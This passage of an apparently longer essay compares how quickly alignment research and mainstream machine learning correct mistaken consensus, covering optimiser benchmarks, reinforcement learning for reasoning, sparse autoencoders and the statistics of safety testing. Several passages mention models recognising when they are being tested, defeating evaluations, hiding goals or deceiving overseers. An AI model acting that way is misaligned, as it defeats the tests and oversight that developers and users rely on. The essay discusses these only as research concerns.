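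Re-tests can also disagree. At about the same time, Semenov and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that two relatives of AdamW beat Muon, one of AdamW's best-known rivals, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly ahead of one of the two. Wen's group suspects the main reason is batch size, since Semenov's group did most of its tuning on much smaller batches. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine aspects of AdamW that a fair comparison should tune, and warns that running a new optimiser with AdamW's settings is just as unfair as under-tuning AdamW.

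A year after Wen's study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still repeats the claim that Muon is about twice as efficient, but finds only a narrow advantage in its own fine-tuning experiments. Wen's results don't quite refute that claim, which concerned models of several billion parameters, larger than any that Wen's group trained. Moonshot's model Kimi K2 used a version of Muon, but *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes relatives of Adam as still the most common choice for training large language models. A version of AdamW came first among 13 entries in the latest round of AlgoPerf, a public competition between optimisers. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes a large share of any optimiser's practical performance to tuning.

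### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 looked like a clear success. Their developers trained them on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, using reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. Many researchers believed this training taught the models to reason in ways they could not before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that belief by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

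The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The untrained model has a 5% chance of solving either problem on each attempt. Training raises its chance on the first problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But over 128 attempts, the untrained model has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.95¹²⁸), while the trained model can only ever solve the first.

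Lucky guesses could also have favoured the untrained models, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in one dataset. The untrained model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

This result weakens one explanation of the gains, but the gains are real, since someone who wants a right answer the first time is better off with the trained model. The models were fairly small by today's standards, so the finding is weak evidence about what much larger training runs have achieved since. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method has this limit, because a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempt to learn from. It argues that putting the problems in a better order can overcome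 the limit. The two sides now disagree about which version of the method works, which is a healthier dispute than most of those over SAEs.

### Why feedback from deployment matters

Mainstream machine learning also has weak baselines, repeated errors and misleading metrics, so the argument that alignment is worse has to rest on something else. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to feedback. All four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

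Someone who wants a model to be better at mathematics can train it, score it on fresh problems, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot test whether a powerful model will act against its users by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so they rely on proxies. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement about what results from these proxies imply is systematically flawed.

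Other sciences have survived bad judgement because later work exposed it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 discredited the idea. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

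Adding more tests may help less than it seems. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all five share a false assumption that would make them pass it, such as that the model doesn't know it is being tested. The chance is then at least 5%, which is 5,000 times higher. Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests makes this a realistic worry.

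The argument is about a future plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. It includes no count of past errors or comparison with the record of other fields. It is also much weaker for some questions than for others. Whether a probe detects harmful requests better than an SAE does is about as easy to measure as the speed of an optimiser, and researchers can test it without releasing a dangerous model. Mainstream researchers sometimes lack a good measure too. A GAN that stored its training images would have scored perfectly on the usual tests of image quality.

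### Showing that something will not happen

Navaie gives a second reason to expect alignment to be more prone to premature consensus. Alignment researchers often want to show that a system will not do something, and a handful of successful tests is almost no evidence of that, though it is good evidence that a system can do something, which is what mainstream researchers usually want to show. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that neither the users nor the model are trying to defeat the test.

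If alignment researchers judge claims of absence by the standards of ordinary machine learning, they will accept them too early. That is a good reason to demand more evidence, but it doesn't show that they do accept claims earlier than other researchers. Many of their claims are also of the ordinary, positive kind, such as "this feature responds to Arabic text", which can be supported without proving that something is absent.

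Navaie tried to find out what alignment researchers actually do. His pilot covered four papers on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Only four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were papers on safety testing or robustness, where such results are the subject. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. None cited an independent check, and for a count of zero the upper end of the 95% interval is

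$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{10+3.84} = 27.8\%$$

where $n$ is the number of papers and $z$ is 1.96.

The pilot included no papers from mainstream machine learning, which is a more serious weakness for comparing fields than its small sample. It also had only one coder. Navaie's planned follow-up will have two coders and at least 30 papers, but it will again cover only alignment. He writes that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI. If 5% of alignment papers and 15% of other machine-learning papers cited an independent check, a study would need about 140 papers from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

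The measure is also biased against new work. A paper that presents a new method usually can't cite a replication, because nobody else has seen the method yet. Outside audits before publication are possible but very rare in every field. A better study would follow each paper for a few years and record whether someone else tested its main claim. *Towards Monosemanticity* would do rather well by that standard, although it would have scored zero at publication.

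### Self-criticism in a small field

Potts has been as hard on the SAE enthusiasts as anyone, but he doesn't accept that interpretability is in worse shape than the rest of AI. He thinks its researchers agonise over their methods and minor setbacks more than any other group in the field. He compares it with post-training, the work of turning a raw language model into a useful one, which by mid-2026 was among the best-funded areas of AI research. Papers on post-training reported that some supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, because the models had already seen the test problems, and that the training added little to the underlying model. Other papers reported the opposite. Nobody declared a crisis, and the researchers carried on and, as Potts says, made progress.

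Interpretability has a good record of public retraction for a field its size. Examples include Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs and the follow-up tests by the creators of natural language autoencoders. Mainstream machine learning has examples too. Lucic and colleagues thank Goodfellow and the inventors of two other GAN variants for discussing the work with them, and some inventors of Transformer modifications helped test those modifications.

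But researchers can worry about a method for years without correcting it, while hiring and teaching go on as before. SAE papers made up about the same share of the field's output in 2025 as in 2024. The post-training researchers had a better reason to stay calm than Potts's account suggests. Their models kept getting better at tasks people pay for, so a wrong explanation of the gains did limited damage. An interpretability researcher whose explanation is wrong may have no other useful result.

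Commercial pressure can both strengthen a fashion and correct it. Companies can pour money into whatever looks promising, which can carry a fashion much further than academic enthusiasm would, but they also lose money on their mistakes. Wen and colleagues put pretraining at more than 95% of the total training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model, so a company that switched to a slower optimiser would soon notice the extra expense. It would get no such warning from a useless deception detector, because it hoped to see no alarms anyway.

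### From influential claim to strong re-test

A crude way to compare the fields is to measure how long an influential claim lasted before someone tested it properly. For most of the machine-learning cases, only the year of the original claim is easy to establish, so the table gives a range. The longest interval assumes the claim appeared in January of that year. The shortest assumes it appeared in December, or in the month of the re-test if that was earlier.

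| Case | Influential claim | First strong re-test | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | AxBench, January 2025 | 15 |
| GAN variants | Wasserstein GAN, 2017 | Lucic and colleagues, November 2017 | 0–10 |
| Metric learning | Paper with weak baselines, 2016 | Musgrave and colleagues, March 2020 | 39–50 |
| Transformer modifications | Universal Transformer, 2018 | Narang and colleagues, February 2021 | 26–37 |
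| Optimisers | Muon, 2024 | Wen and colleagues, September 2025 | 9–20 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Yue and colleagues, April 2025 | 0–3 |

The midpoints of the five machine-learning ranges are 5, 44.5, 31.5, 14.5 and 1.5 months, with a median of 14.5 and a mean of 19.4. The figure for SAEs is 15 months, which is almost exactly typical by the median.

This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because one alignment case can't show whether re-tests normally take longer in alignment. If SAEs and the five other cases came from the same distribution, SAEs would still be the fastest or the slowest of the six a third of the time. If re-tests in alignment normally took twice as long, 30 months would still have been well within the range.

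The dates are also partly a matter of choice. Treating Golden Gate Claude as the influential event moves the start to May 2024 and gives 8 months, while treating only DeepMind's results as strong enough moves the end to March 2025 and gives 17. For Transformers, an earlier or later modification would be as reasonable a choice as the Universal Transformer and would change the figure by a year or more. Adding contrast-consistent search, which lasted about a year, and natural language autoencoders, which lasted a few months, would make alignment look quicker than the rest of machine learning.

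The worst problem with such a table is that it can't include claims nobody has re-tested. Suppose two fields each adopt ten bad methods. One exposes all ten, after three years on average, while the other exposes three within a year and never discovers the remaining seven. The table would make the second field look at least three times as fast at exposing bad methods. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about alignment, it is the field where untested claims are most likely to accumulate unnoticed.

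### How often, how long and at what cost

"More prone" can mean that a field converges prematurely more often, that its errors last longer, or that they do more damage. The answer for alignment differs in each case.

The evidence doesn't show which field converges too early more often. Zhao and colleagues found that 17 of 19 modifications did not clearly help, but that is the failure rate of published ideas, most of which never became standard. Nobody has listed every method that each field widely adopted in a given period and checked which ones had passed a serious test first, which is what a comparison would require. Academic researchers in mainstream machine learning plainly crowd into lines of work on poor evidence, as the metric-learning papers show. But unlike much of alignment, mainstream machine learning also includes people who train and sell large models, and they adopt little that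 doesn't work for them. They kept using AdamW through years of claims that another optimiser was twice as fast. They also adopted SwiGLU, one of the small changes that did well in Narang and colleagues' re-test, and it is now part of the baseline that newer modifications have to beat.

How long errors last depends more on the subfield than on whether the work counts as alignment. Detecting harmful requests, steering a model towards a known topic, resisting known jailbreaks and following everyday instructions all have usable tests, so a bad method in one of these areas should last about as long as a bad optimiser, from months to a few years. The SAE record is consistent with this. Once researchers had a suitable task, one team compared SAEs with linear probes in a single project.

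Other parts of alignment have no test that would settle the question, such as detecting strategic deception in systems more capable than today's, supervising work that no person can check, and showing that a model has no hidden goals. Here alignment is probably worse than nearly all of mainstream machine learning. Researchers could correct a mistaken belief about GANs once someone paid for enough computing time. Lucic and colleagues needed the equivalent of about seven years on a single chip, which a company can finish in days by using many chips. But a mistaken belief about how a method will perform on a future system could last until that system exists, however much anyone spends.

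Alignment and mainstream machine learning differ most in the consequences of a mistaken consensus. When a training method turns out to be useless, researchers have wasted time and a company has wasted electricity. The SAE episode was similar. It took up perhaps a hundred people's work for a year or two, and some of that work produced tools and datasets that others still use. It cost far less than companies spend on training runs, although it was a large share of the work in a small field.

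A flawed alignment method can do serious harm when a developer relies on it to decide whether to release a model. The harm then depends little on how many researchers adopted the method, so a technique used by one team in one safety audit could do more harm than one that became fashionable across the whole field. Wrongly judging a chatbot safe may lead to an embarrassing product and a quick repair, but the same mistake about a system that can hide what it is doing and has access to important infrastructure might leave nobody able to repair anything.
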